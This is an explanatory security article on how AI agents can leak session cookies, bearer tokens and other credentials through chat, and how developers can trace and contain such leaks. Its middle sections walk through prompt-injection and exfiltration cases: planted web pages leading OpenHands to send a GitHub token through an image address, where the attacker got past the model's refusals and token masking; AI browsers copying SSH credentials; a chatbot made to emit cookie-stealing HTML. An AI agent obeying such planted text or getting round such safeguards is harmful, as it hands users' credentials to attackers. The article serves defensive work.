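# Stopping AI agents from revealing session cookies, tokens and request data through chat

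## Session cookies, web requests and what an AI agent sees

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model, which produces text, to software that turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a mailbox, reading a web page or looking up an order. Most people use an agent through a chat window in a browser. The chat window runs on ordinary web technology, which relies on credentials. A credential is any value that grants access, such as a password, an API key (a password for programs) or a session cookie.

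A person can ask an agent to print a credential in its reply, or plant text in a web page or email that leads the agent to reveal someone else's credential. Whether either attempt can work depends first on whether the credential was ever in the text the model received. Determining this for a given agent requires knowing what a web request contains and where each part goes.

### The parts of a web request

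When someone types a question into a shop's chat window and presses Enter, the browser sends the shop's server a request. This one is invented and much shortened:

```
POST /api/chat?conversation=4821 HTTP/1.1
Host: assistant.example.com
User-Agent: ExampleBrowser/12.0
Content-Type: application/json
Authorization: Bearer INVENTED-TOKEN
Cookie: session=INVENTED-SESSION-VALUE; lang=en-GB

{"message": "When does my order arrive?"}
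```

The first line holds the method and most of the address. The method, POST, means the browser is submitting something. In the address, `/api/chat` is the part of the site that handles chat messages, and the piece after the question mark identifies the conversation. The Host line supplies the rest of the address. The lines from Host to Cookie are headers, which are labelled information for the server. Here they include the browser's name, the format of the body and two credentials. The body comes after the blank line and contains what the person typed. The request data consists of the address, the headers (including the cookie) and the body.

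In this request, only the values after `session=` and `Bearer` grant access. Many applications use just one of these, but the example shows both. The language preference is useless to a thief, and so is the conversation number if the server checks that conversation 4821 belongs to the person requesting it. If the server skips that check, the number is in effect a credential that is easy to guess.

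Secrets can also appear elsewhere in a request. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the standard for bearer tokens, describe how a program may put a token in the Authorization header, the body or the address. They advise against the address because servers are very likely to log it. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the standard for cookies, raises the possibility of putting the secret in the address instead of a cookie. Password-reset links work that way, so a harmless-looking link in a transcript may deserve the same care as a cookie.

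### Session cookies, bearer tokens and JWTs

The basic web protocol doesn't link one request to the one before, so servers use cookies to connect them. After a login, the server sends a Set-Cookie header containing a name and a value, and the browser stores the pair and returns it with later requests. In Barth's example, the value is sixteen random-looking characters that mean nothing by themselves. The server uses them as a key to look up its own record of the session, which holds the user's identity and whatever else the application needs. A cookie used this way is called a session cookie. Barth counts this as a safety measure because a thief who reads the cookie learns only how to interact with that one server as that one user.

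Access to the session is usually all a thief wants. Once a server has checked a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone, it records this in the session and does not ask again at every click. Anyone who later presents the cookie gets the session already logged in. MITRE ATT&CK's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes how this bypasses some forms of multi-factor login. The attacker imports the cookie into their own browser and uses the site as the victim until the session ends. Cookies often stay valid even when nobody is using the application, and Barth gives two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier. Encrypting and signing the cookie does not help, because the attacker can move it to another browser without being able to read it. A server can, however, demand the second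 factor again before certain actions, such as a payment.

Criminals steal session cookies because a cookie can get them into an account without logging in. *Defending against Session Hijacking*, written by Diallo, Peel and Winterford for the login company Okta, cites research that Google commissioned in 2019, in which multi-factor login stopped 99% of automated attacks on credentials and 93% of phishing campaigns. It also reports a spread of malware that extracts session cookies from the browser. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the hacking group Star Blizzard used cookies stolen with the phishing tool EvilGinx to get past the second factor on victims' email accounts, and another group, APT29, used stolen cookies to reach cloud resources during the SolarWinds compromise. Criminals also sell stolen cookies. According to Sophos' *Cookie stealing the new perimeter bypass*, members of the Lapsus$ extortion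 group claimed that they had bought an Electronic Arts employee's cookie from a criminal marketplace and used it to enter the company's Slack. None of these thefts involved a chat with an AI agent, but they show what an attacker could do with a cookie that an agent revealed.

A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever presents it, with no further proof of identity. A session cookie normally works the same way. They differ mostly by custom, since browsers send cookies while programs, such as an agent's calendar tool, tend to send bearer tokens. Lifetimes vary. In Jones and Hardt's sample response, the server issues a token that lasts 3,600 seconds and a refresh token that the program can use to get the next one. Someone who steals only the first token can use it for an hour at most, but stealing the refresh token as well may give them access for much longer.

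Many bearer tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines a JWT as a string of encoded parts separated by full stops. A signed JWT usually has three parts: a header that names the signing method, a set of claims, and the signature. In the paper's worked example, the claims name the issuer, set an expiry time in March 2011 and assert administrator rights. The claims in a signed JWT are encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who sees the token can read them. The signature prevents a thief from changing the claims but not from using the token as it stands. A server must refuse a JWT after its expiry time, allowing a few minutes for clocks that disagree, but the standard makes the expiry claim optional, so a token may have no end date of its own.

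Websites had to protect cookies from theft long before they used language models. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker uses a flaw in a trusted site to run code in another person's browser as part of that site. The code can read any cookie available to the page's scripts. The HttpOnly cookie setting stops scripts from reading a cookie, but the browser still sends it with requests. A site can also send a Content Security Policy (CSP) with a page to limit which scripts the page may run and which servers it may contact.

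All of this protection operates inside the browser. Barth points out that the browser returns only the cookie's name and value, so the server cannot tell from the Cookie header whether HttpOnly was set. The session cookie reaches the server as ordinary text, and software there can copy it anywhere. The coming revision of the standard is unlikely to change this. The IETF's *Protocol Action* announces the revision's approval, and the working copy, *Cookies* by Bingler, West and Wilander (2026), keeps the same example of a session identifier with HttpOnly set.

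### One chat turn from browser to tool and back

Take the customer who asked when the order would arrive. In a conventional design the question travels as follows.

1. The browser holds the session cookie and attaches it to the request. The customer does nothing to bring this about and normally never sees it.

2. The shop's application server receives the whole request, so browser and server now both hold the cookie. (Any proxy that decrypts traffic in front of the server holds it too.) The server looks up the session and finds that this is, say, customer 5510. For most purposes the cookie has now done its work.

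3. The server assembles the context, which is all the text that the model receives for one reply: the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier messages and the new question. It sends this text to the model, often at another company, in a fresh web request with its own headers. Those headers contain the shop's API key for the model service. The customer's cookie stays behind on the shop's server, and the model receives neither credential, because the model service reads the key itself and passes on only the text.

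4. The model produces a short piece of text that names a tool, such as an order lookup, and the details to look up. The text does nothing by itself. The shop's server reads it and decides whether to run the tool.

5. The tool queries the order system. It may need a credential for this, which the tool's code adds to the outgoing request. In some designs that credential is the shop's own, in others a token issued for the customer, and some applications simply forward the customer's cookie, in which case the tool and the order system hold it as well. The model still does not.

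6. The server adds the tool result, the text that the tool returns, to the context and calls the model again. The model writes "Your order should arrive on Thursday", the server sends the sentence to the browser, and the browser displays it. The cookie is where it was at step 2.

A language model does not receive the web request unless software copies it into the context. The request ends at the application server, and the developer's code composes a new text for the model. If that text contains no cookie, a customer who asks for the cookie can get a refusal or an invented string that looks like a cookie, but not the real value. When an agent operates a browser for the user, one of its tools is the browser that holds the cookies, but the model still receives only what the controlling software passes on, which may be the text of a page or a screenshot.

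An agent can make authenticated tool calls without having the credential in its context. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a system in which the agent names a connection, for example to the code-hosting site GitHub, and a trusted component adds the credential afterwards. Code in the agent's sandbox called GitHub and got back an authenticated identity, though the researchers found no credential in the code, its environment or the request it prepared. The test shows that this approach can work, but it was small and the product belongs to the researchers' own company, so it is weak evidence of how often such a system fails.

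Credentials still reach the model's context when an error message carelessly includes them, a tool returns complete headers or a user pastes in a key. They are usually copied again after that, because the model retains nothing between calls and the server normally resends the earlier conversation at each turn. Kenney and colleagues note that a pasted key may also end up in logs, memory stores, generated code and error reports.

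Developers sometimes put credentials into the context deliberately. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the security non-profit OWASP, describes a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that contains the login details for a tool. OWASP treats storing the secret there as the main fault, more than its later disclosure. It also warns developers against leaving session management and permission checks to the model. In the shop, the server should take the customer's identity from the session at step 2 and apply it to the lookup at step 5. If it accepted any customer number the model supplied, a customer could get a stranger's orders by asking persuasively, even if no cookie leaked.

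### Instructions and data in one context

The contents of a model's context matter because a developer can't write "never reveal this" beside a secret and count on the model to obey. This is due to how the model receives text. Cohesity, a data-security company, explains in its advisory *AI Prompt Injection* that the developer's instructions, the conversation, the user's input and any retrieved documents reach the model as one continuous stream of text fragments. (Engineers also call these fragments tokens, but they are unrelated to access tokens.) Labels in the stream mark which part came from the developer, the user or a tool, and model makers train their models to give the developer's part more weight. Cohesity describes these labels as soft signals, which a model tends to respect but which nothing enforces.

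*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two attacks. In SQL injection, the older of the two, an attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can thoroughly prevent this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next fragment from all the text so far, and an order inside a document is text like any other. In David C's view, training and clearer marking of outside material lower the odds of a successful attack but may never remove the risk. His argument rests on how present models work and doesn't prove that every possible model would be vulnerable, but that distinction makes no practical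 difference to a developer with a live cookie in the context.

Attacks on this weakness are called prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the person chatting types the manipulating instructions, while in indirect prompt injection, the agent reads them in a page, file or message. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate who has never had access to the system hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

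Direct and indirect injection differ in whose credentials are at risk. A user who talks an agent into printing their own session cookie gains little, because their browser already holds it and its developer tools will display it. Direct injection is useful to an attacker when the context contains a credential belonging to the company or another user. In indirect injection, the victim triggers the attack by asking for something ordinary, such as a summary of today's email, and the credential at risk can be the victim's own. Because the attacker is not in the chat, they also need exfiltration, a way to move the credential somewhere they can read it.

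David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to misuse its authority. Barth applied the same term to browsers in 2011, because a browser attaches a site's cookie even to some requests that a hostile page triggers. The attacker can then use the user's authority without learning the cookie's value. An attacker can abuse an agent in the same way. Keeping the cookie out of the context stops the model from disclosing it, but Kenney and colleagues concede that an agent in their own design, which holds no secrets, can still carry out a destructive operation that its connections permit.

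## How an attacker gets a credential out through chat

An attacker can ask an agent for a credential, plant text that makes the agent send one elsewhere, or get the agent to write a reply that runs as code in someone else's browser. Each route depends on a different weakness, so a developer who blocks one may leave the other two open.

### Asking for the value

The simplest attack is to ask the agent for the token, cookie or raw headers, perhaps claiming to be debugging. This can work only if the value is already in the agent's context or one of its tools can fetch it. In the shop described earlier, neither was true of the session cookie. But if the developer added a troubleshooting tool that returned the full incoming request, an attacker might get the cookie just by asking.

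Developers are more likely to check the agent's instructions for secrets than to work out everything its tools can read. A file tool may be able to read a configuration file that contains passwords. A tool that runs commands can usually list the environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program and often include API keys. In Synack's *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot*, a security tester describes getting into an internal application by typing "admin" as the username, then asking a chatbot there what it could do. It replied that it could query employee data and run database commands. That case concerned data, not credentials, but a tool with the same access would also return any session identifiers or keys in the tables it could read.

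### Planting text that sends the value out

To steal a credential through indirect prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads text the attacker can write, has access to the credential and can send data out. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The data may leave through a feature people don't usually think of as a way to send it, such as a chat window that displays pictures.

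Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, a security blog post, describes such an attack on OpenHands, a coding agent made by All-Hands AI. OpenHands works inside a container, an environment walled off from the rest of the computer, and in the test the container held a GitHub token. The blog's author planted instructions in a web page. When OpenHands read the page, it found the token and wrote it into the address of an image on the author's server. The chat window then fetched the image to display it, and the request sent the token to the server without the user having to click anything.

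The model refused the author's first attempts, and OpenHands masked the token when it detected it in the output. The author got past both safeguards with small changes to the planted text.

The vendor, All-Hands AI, was slow to respond. The author reported the flaw privately on 13 March 2025, opened a public ticket on 30 March because nobody was assessing the project's security reports, and published on 9 August, when the flaw was still unfixed. The company replied that day. Five days later, *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (Brennan, 2025) gave the company's view. In Brennan's test, OpenHands refused to send a GitHub token to an innocent-looking site, but he called such refusals "a soft block, not a hard one" because the model's behaviour varies. He also wrote that the company had not yet seen a real-world attack.

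Brennan recommended, among other things, network rules that limit which sites the agent can reach from its container. Those rules would stop the agent from contacting an attacker's server directly, but they would probably not have stopped this leak, because the user's browser, which is outside the container, fetched the image. Embrace The Red had asked for the chat window to stop loading images from untrusted sites, a fix that Brennan's post doesn't mention.

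OpenAI later had to make that change in its Codex desktop app for macOS. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-14898*, an entry in a vulnerability database, the app automatically fetched remote images in the model's replies, so attackers could use planted text to steal API keys, source code and data from connected tools. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14898* says version 26.527.31326 fixes the flaw by no longer loading such images. Rapid7 knows of no attacks that used the flaw.

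An agent that operates a browser can also carry the credential to the attacker's page. LayerX, a security company, demonstrated this in an attack it called BioShocking. It built a web page containing a puzzle and asked five AI browsers (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser and Sigma Browser) and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome to solve it. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers to simple sums, and the agents learned to give them. The next instruction on the page was to open another address and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirected to a GitHub repository in the user's logged-in session, where a file held credentials for SSH, a standard way to log in to remote computers. All six products copied the credentials and handed them over to finish the game.

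The browser attached the GitHub session cookie to the request, as it does for any page on the site, and the page that came back contained the SSH credentials. The attack did not need the cookie to enter the model's context, so hiding a login cookie from the model does not protect secrets on pages that the login gives access to.

LayerX reported the problem to five of the vendors in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed the report on Comet without acting, Anthropic's patch failed, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never answered. When the findings came out in June 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) and SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* repeated this account without independently confirming it. The credentials were harmless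 text in what *BioShocking AI* (Underhill, 2026) describes as a mock employer repository. The result shows that all six products could fail when tested, which for most was in 2025, but not how often, because LayerX doesn't say how many times it ran the puzzle on each.

A University of Washington team attacked the AI browser ChatGPT Atlas by having one website steal information from another site embedded in its page. The team found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* reports that the security company Zenity Labs hid instructions in a calendar invite. When a user asked Comet to handle the invite, the agent read files on the user's computer and sent them out while still giving the expected reply.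 A second version stole credentials through the agent's access to a password manager. Perplexity addressed the underlying fault in the browser before Zenity published.

These were all demonstrations, but people also plant such text on real websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the security company Forcepoint found ten examples, including an instruction for any agent reading the page to hand over its secret API key. The article doesn't report that any agent obeyed.

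### Getting a reader's browser to run the reply

An attacker can also use cross-site scripting to steal a cookie that the model never receives. The attacker gets the agent to write a reply in HTML that contains a script. If the chat page inserts that reply unchanged, the script can send the reader's cookie to the attacker.

This attack works only if the page renders the model's reply as live HTML, the cookie lacks the HttpOnly setting, and any Content Security Policy on the page lets the script run and contact the attacker's server. Removing every secret from the model's context does not prevent it.

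The attacker usually wants someone else to read the chatbot's reply. Daily Security Review's *Security Flaw in Yellow.ai Chatbot Allowed Cookie Theft and Account Hijacking* describes how a few prompts led a customer-service chatbot to produce malicious HTML, which the system stored in the conversation history. When a human support worker opened the conversation, the worker's browser ran the code and sent the worker's session cookie to an outside server, so the attacker could take over the session. CPO Magazine reported that researchers also stole session cookies through Lenovo's support chatbot. Microsoft's severity ratings for online services list cross-site scripting as an example of a Critical flaw when it can compromise session tokens or sensitive cookies without any action by the victim.

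### Four questions for a suspected leak

Suppose that a user sends in a screenshot of a chat in which the agent has printed something that looks like a token. Whoever receives the report needs to know how urgent it is, and can find out by asking:

1. Is the value real, or did the model invent it?
2. Is it still valid?
3. Whose access does it grant?
4. Who received it?

It is hard to tell from a credential's appearance whether it is real. Models learn from documentation full of sample credentials, so a model with no token to reveal may make up a convincing one. This happens often enough that companies with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have rules about it. OpenAI's security bounty does not pay for "getting the model to pretend to give you answers to secrets", and its policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws, also excludes model hallucinations.

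Some of these reports may be correct. A researcher who publishes at requilence received ChatGPT replies that he took to be other people's conversations. They were coherent, came in several languages and included a financial analysis of an obscure company. When he asked ChatGPT for the same analysis without web search, it replied that it lacked the data, and he took this as proof that the original came from a real user's session. OpenAI responded on Hacker News that the model had produced the text without any input and that such text naturally looks coherent. The researcher's test doesn't prove that the text came from another user, because a model may reply that it lacks data in one conversation and make up figures in another. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's explanation, since they can't search its records. Bugcrowd's *URGENT* describes a ChatGPT reply to another user, Adam Uzonyi, containing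 detailed information that came from neither his account nor his uploads. According to *URGENT*, the bounty programme rated his report critical and paid him $2,000.

A suspected credential is easier to judge than a suspected conversation, because the service that issued it can usually check.

### Checking a value without using it

Sending the value to the service to see whether it works is a bad idea for anyone, because a real value would log the tester in as someone else. OpenAI's bounty rules forbid using other people's data and require a researcher who comes across any to stop testing, report it and delete all copies. If the company's own staff replay the value, they add a log entry that may later look like the attacker's, and they can prolong a session that was about to expire. A rejection wouldn't prove that the model invented the value, either, because a real one might have expired.

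Comparing hashes avoids all this. A hash function turns a string of any length into a short fingerprint. The same string always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives an entirely different one, and recovering a long random value from its fingerprint is infeasible. The investigator can therefore search the service's records for a matching fingerprint without presenting the credential to anything that would accept it.

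GitHub offers business customers a version of this. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, the audit log records a SHA-256 hash of the token used for authentication, along with the token's type and, where they apply, its scopes (the permissions it carries). An administrator who learns of a compromised token can search the log for everything done with it. If they have only the raw token, they must first compute its hash, as GitHub's *Identifying audit log events performed by an access token* explains.

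For a service that keeps hashes of the credentials it issues, the check might go like this:

1. Copy the value to a machine that the security team controls. Remove the cookie's name or the word "Bearer", along with any stray spaces or line breaks, and undo any encoding that the value picked up on its way out.
2. Compute the hash on that machine, using the same function as the service. Pasting the value into a hash calculator on a public website would leak it again.
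3. Search for the hash in the records of sessions, access tokens and API keys.
4. If there is a match, read the owner, the permissions, the expiry time and any revocation from the record.

A match proves that the value is real, and the record should also show whether it is valid and what it gives access to. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the model may have miscopied one character of a real credential, the screenshot may have cut off the end, or another company may have issued it. An audit log records tokens that have been used, so it may also have no entry for a token nobody has used yet. Before deciding that the model invented the value, the investigator should search the context the model had when it wrote that reply. If the string, or nearly all of it, appears in a tool result, the model copied it from there.

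If a service stores session identifiers in plain text, its staff can hash the stored values inside the session database and compare the hashes. With a JWT, the server may have no record of the token, but it can check the signature with its own key and read the owner and expiry time from the claims, without sending the token anywhere. A valid signature shows that the service issued the token. If the service can revoke tokens early, it has to check separately whether this one has been revoked.

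An expired credential is less urgent, but the path that leaked it is probably still open and may leak a valid one next time. A credential's permissions matter as much as who owns it, because a token that can only read a public calendar is a smaller problem than one that can change code.

Besides the user, a reply can reach colleagues who share the conversation, support staff, the model provider and anyone with access to the logs. Even a reply that the application blocked may leak data. PromptArmor, a security company, describes an attack in which a second model stopped a malicious reply from reaching the user, but the reply stayed in the model provider's log. When someone opened it in the log viewer, the viewer loaded an image in the reply, which sent the victim's financial and identity data to the attacker.

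### Three leaks compared

**A user sees their own cookie.** The shop's agent prints a session cookie to the customer who asked for it. The hash matches a live session belonging to customer 5510, who is the person in the chat, and nobody else has seen the conversation. Many developers would call this harmless, with good reason, since the customer's browser already held the cookie and it opens only the customer's own account. Bug bounty rules also tend to focus on attacks that have a victim, which this case lacks. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for AI safety problems, under prompt injection it covered attacks in which someone else's text takes over a victim's agent, and it asked that they work at least half the time.

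That argument holds as long as the cookie stays between the customer and the shop, which is hard to ensure once it appears in a chat transcript. The customer may post a screenshot or share the conversation with a friend, and a support worker may open it. If the cookie was set to HttpOnly, showing it in the chat also defeats that protection, because scripts that could not read the cookie can read the text of the page. The server also resends the cookie to the agent with the rest of the conversation at each turn, so an instruction planted in the next web page the agent reads could make it send the cookie to an attacker. These risks last until the cookie stops working. The leak also shows that the developer's code copies cookies into the context, presumably for every customer. It is fair to treat the single event as minor, but the code needs fixing before someone other than the customer finds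 a way to exploit it.

**A user sees the service's shared token.** This time the agent prints the token that the shop's lookup tool uses to query the order system. The hash matches a service account instead of a customer, the token is valid for months, and it can read every order in the shop. This is a serious leak even if the customer asked out of curiosity and the value never left their screen, because they now have access to other people's data. Anyone else who asked the same question may have the token too, so the shop has to search its old transcripts to find out who received it. Some keys, such as those that display a map on a web page, are meant to be public and allow little, so finding one in a chat is not a concern once the shop has confirmed the key's limits.

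**A stranger receives a user's token.** This would have happened in the OpenHands test if the planted page had belonged to a criminal. The token is real and gives access to whatever the user allowed the agent to use on GitHub. The recipient is unknown and took it deliberately. The user may have noticed only a missing picture in the chat. The investigator can search GitHub's audit log by hash for any use of the token, but an empty result may only mean that the thief hasn't used it yet. An attack that fails nine times in ten can still succeed, because the attacker can leave the text where many agents will read it and needs only one of them to comply. For this leak, unlike the other two, the company should revoke the credential before finishing the investigation.

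## Tracing how credentials reach the model

To trace a credential, a developer starts with the text that the server sends to the model and works back to the code that supplied it. The developer needs to run the agent to see what reached the model in a few conversations, and read the code to find what could reach it in others.

### Listing the entry points

For an agent like the shop's, the search might go as follows.

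1. Make a test copy of the agent with its own accounts and credentials, which give access to nothing real. Make each credential a different, recognisable value, so that a string found in the context identifies its source.
2. Hold several ordinary conversations and save every request to the model in full. Include one conversation in which a tool fails and one in which the user's login expires halfway.
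3. Search the saved requests for the test credentials, both as plain text and in the encodings that web software commonly uses.
4. Go through the saved requests again and find the code that supplied each piece of text, including the pieces with no credential in them. List everything that code can read.
5. For each credential that could get through, record whose it is, what has to happen first and where copies would end up.

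Reading the code catches leaks before they happen. Code that copies a whole customer record into the context is harmless while the record holds only a name and a language, but it starts leaking once someone adds an access token to the record.

### Prompt templates and tool parameters

A prompt template is text with gaps that the server fills for each conversation with data such as the customer's name and recent orders. Many developers pass the template the whole user or session object so that they don't have to change what they pass when someone wants another field. That object may include the session identifier or a token for the user's calendar. This practice is visible in the code as a template that inserts an object instead of named fields, and in a saved request as a block of field names and values near the top, many of which no reply ever uses. A credential that enters this way is in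 every conversation from the first message, so a user can ask for it without triggering a tool.

Some tools have a parameter called `token` or `api_key` that the model must fill in, so the credential has to be in the context before the tool can run. Passing a user's credential to a function this way is natural in ordinary programming. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes a community-written connector for the design program Figma that takes the user's API token through a tool call and saves it to a file that other accounts on the computer can read. An auditor can find this entry point by looking for the parameter's name in the tool description or its value in any record of the call.

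Written instructions can have the same effect as a parameter. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs to teach an agent a task. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports that a scan of all 3,984 skills on the ClawHub marketplace found 283 that make agents handle credentials or other sensitive data unsafely. One, which gives an agent an email address, has the agent write its API key into every command it runs. Snyk sells the scanner, and the article doesn't give its error rate, but the skills reproduced in the article do contain the instructions it describes.

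### Tool results, errors and printed output

Tools often return a web service's whole response, including the headers. The developer may not know which fields the model will need, and has little reason to trim the response because models handle untidy data well. Header names such as `Set-Cookie` or `Authorization` in a tool result are a sign that credentials may be reaching the model.

In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server runs a function and returns the result to the agent's software, which adds it to the model's context. The function contains no line that visibly sends data anywhere, so a code reviewer or scanner looking for outgoing requests will miss the leak.

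Yan and colleagues built a scanner for such flows and ran it on 10,655 MCP servers, flagging 1,317 (12.4%). This is limited evidence about what reaches the model's context, because the scanner flagged 1,110 servers for printing or logging something that looked like a secret, and at most 53 for passing sensitive data to a tool result or an outgoing web request. The scanner also counts an API key in the header of an outgoing request as a leak, although programs normally use API keys this way. The team checked 200 flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192. They report no missed leaks, but they could not have found any because they checked only flagged servers.

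Credentials can also reach the model through error messages. Developers return these messages to the model because it can often correct a mistake, such as a misspelled field name, and try again. But a message can expose credentials if it includes a stack trace, which is the list of function calls under way when the program failed, along with the values those functions were using. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe a large organisation's AI assistant whose web framework, Django, was running in debug mode on the public internet. One malformed request, sent without logging in, produced an error page that listed the program's environment variables, including the administrator's username and password. With those, the researchers could read every conversation, and they found employees' live bearer tokens in plain text.

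The model played no part in that case, but if an agent's tool had received the same page and returned it, the administrator's password would have entered the context. File paths and line numbers in a tool result are signs of this entry point. They rarely appear in a demonstration, where everything works, so the developer has to cause some failures on purpose.

Printed debug output reaches the model in agents that run scripts as commands. A programmer investigating a failed login may add a line that prints the token and forget to remove it. When an agent runs the script, everything the script prints goes into the tool result, so the model receives the token along with the answer. If the tool is instead a function on the shop's server, printed output normally goes to the server's log and only the return value goes to the model. The developer has to find out which arrangement their framework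 uses.

### How often skills leak credentials

The largest study of this problem suggests that forgotten print statements are the most common fault. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that the SkillsMP marketplace held on 12 February 2026.

The researchers narrowed the sample in three steps. They first searched for words and patterns associated with credentials, then analyzed whether the code or instructions handled them unsafely, which left 3,156 skills. Next, they ran each skill with the coding agent Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, each carrying a marker unique to that skill. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task in which outside content, such as a web page, contained a planted instruction to reveal a credential. They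 kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the attacked ones. Finally, three reviewers compared what each remaining skill did with its stated purpose. Most were sending credentials where they were supposed to go. The reviewers judged that 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 by design. One of the malicious skills offered weather forecasts and sent the user's credential file to an attacker.

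The 520 skills had 1,708 separate issues, of which 1,371 were in the careless group.

| Issue in the careless skills | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials in printed output, debug output or API responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Credentials written into the source code or documentation | 249 | 107 |
| Credentials passed insecurely, for example on the command line | 110 | 77 |
| Credentials left in temporary files, command history and similar places | 5 | 5 |

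Chen and colleagues attribute the 1,007 issues, 73.5% of the careless ones, to debug logging through print and `console.log` statements, because agent frameworks feed printed output to the model. The category is slightly wider, since it includes API responses. Printed output was also the most common channel when they counted by skill, affecting 394 of the 520 skills. A Google Workspace skill printed both the access token and the refresh token after login. A web scraping skill had its author's session cookie written into the code, so everyone who installed it got the cookie and sent it with their own requests.

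The paper also reports that 466 of the 520 affected skills (89.6%) were exploitable, meaning that a credential surfaced through at least one channel while the skill ran. The other 54 had credentials in their source code but didn't leak them at runtime. The abstract describes the 89.6% as a share of leaked credentials, but the researchers counted skills.

Chen and colleagues also say the 466 leaked during normal execution, which seems to conflict with their own classification. Only 283 of the 520 skills leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The study included the other 237, which leaked in at most one ordinary run, because they leaked when the content they read contained a planted instruction. So for nearly half of the affected skills, the leak depended mainly on indirect prompt injection. The tests also did not show that an outsider could have collected and used a real credential.

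The true share on SkillsMP could be higher than 3.1%, because the researchers never ran skills that the initial search had excluded. Their code analysis also covered only Python and JavaScript, and it stopped tracking a credential once the code had copied it into another variable. Other marketplaces may have different rates. Reviewers had to judge whether each leak was deliberate, though they mostly agreed. The percentages are for published skills that run on a user's own computer, so they don't show how often a company's customer-service agent leaks credentials. The same printing mistake would still cause a leak if that agent ran scripts in the same way.

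### Sandboxes, links, memory and pasted secrets

Agents that write code usually run it in a sandbox, which is isolated from the rest of the system. Developers put credentials in the sandbox's environment variables because this is the standard advice for keeping them out of source code and many programs look for them there. When these credentials reach the model, the trace is a list of variable names and values in a tool result, or a script that reads a variable and prints it.

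The probes that Kenney and colleagues used on their own system make a good checklist for other sandboxes. The researchers examined the environment variables and the system file that also lists them, 12 places where programs commonly keep credentials, and the folders where hosting platforms place secrets. They also tried two internal addresses at which cloud providers issue credentials to the machine. Developers easily overlook these addresses because code can request a credential from them even when nobody has put one in the sandbox.

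Links can carry credentials too. A download link may include a signature that lets anyone open the file, which saves the user from logging in again. Some services accept a key only in the address. Kenney and colleagues found that FRED, an economic data service, rejected a request that had its API key in a header. The email skill in Snyk's report has the agent give its user an inbox link containing the API key, so an agent following the instructions would print the key in the chat. Long random strings after a question mark are worth checking, as are parameter names such as `key`, `token` and `signature`, because a search for cookies and Authorization headers would miss credentials in links.

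Memory lets an agent keep notes from one conversation to the next. A skill for a prediction market includes instructions for the agent to save its new API key in memory or a configuration file, since the site displays the key only once. According to Snyk, a shopping skill has the agent ask the user for a card number and security code, then offer to remember them after the first purchase. A credential in the first model request of a new conversation, before the user has mentioned it, is a sign that it came from memory.

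Users also paste secrets into the chat themselves, usually because it is the quickest way to get a task done. Some products depend on this, and Trail of Bits describes one called Superargs, a wrapper that lets users type a connector's settings, including credentials, into the chat for the model to pass along. This route can be identified by a credential in one of the user's own messages. A likely cause is setup guides and error messages that tell the user to "provide an API key" without saying where. You can't learn how often users do this by reading the agent's code.

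### Browser tools

An agent that operates a browser can have access to the session cookies of every site where the user is logged in. Many browser agents connect through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface that Chrome's own developer tools use to inspect and control the browser. A program connected this way can read even cookies marked HttpOnly, because that setting only stops the page's scripts from reading them.

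Such a program can use the protocol to read all the browser's cookies for the current address, with a command described in Chrome DevTools' *Network Domain*. React Native's *Network Domain*, a copy of the reference, lists the fields returned for each cookie, including its value and whether it is HttpOnly. The browser can also report each request's raw headers as it sends them, which would include the `Cookie` and `Authorization` lines, and other commands return request and response bodies. Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reported that Google had seen more attackers extracting cookies through this same remote debugging interface after Chrome improved its encryption of stored cookies.

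Which credentials reach the model depends on the tool. A tool that returns screenshots or the visible text of a page won't normally reveal a cookie. A tool that runs scripts in the page can read ordinary cookies and any tokens the site keeps in the page's storage, but not cookies marked HttpOnly. A tool for inspecting network traffic can reveal HttpOnly cookies if it returns headers.

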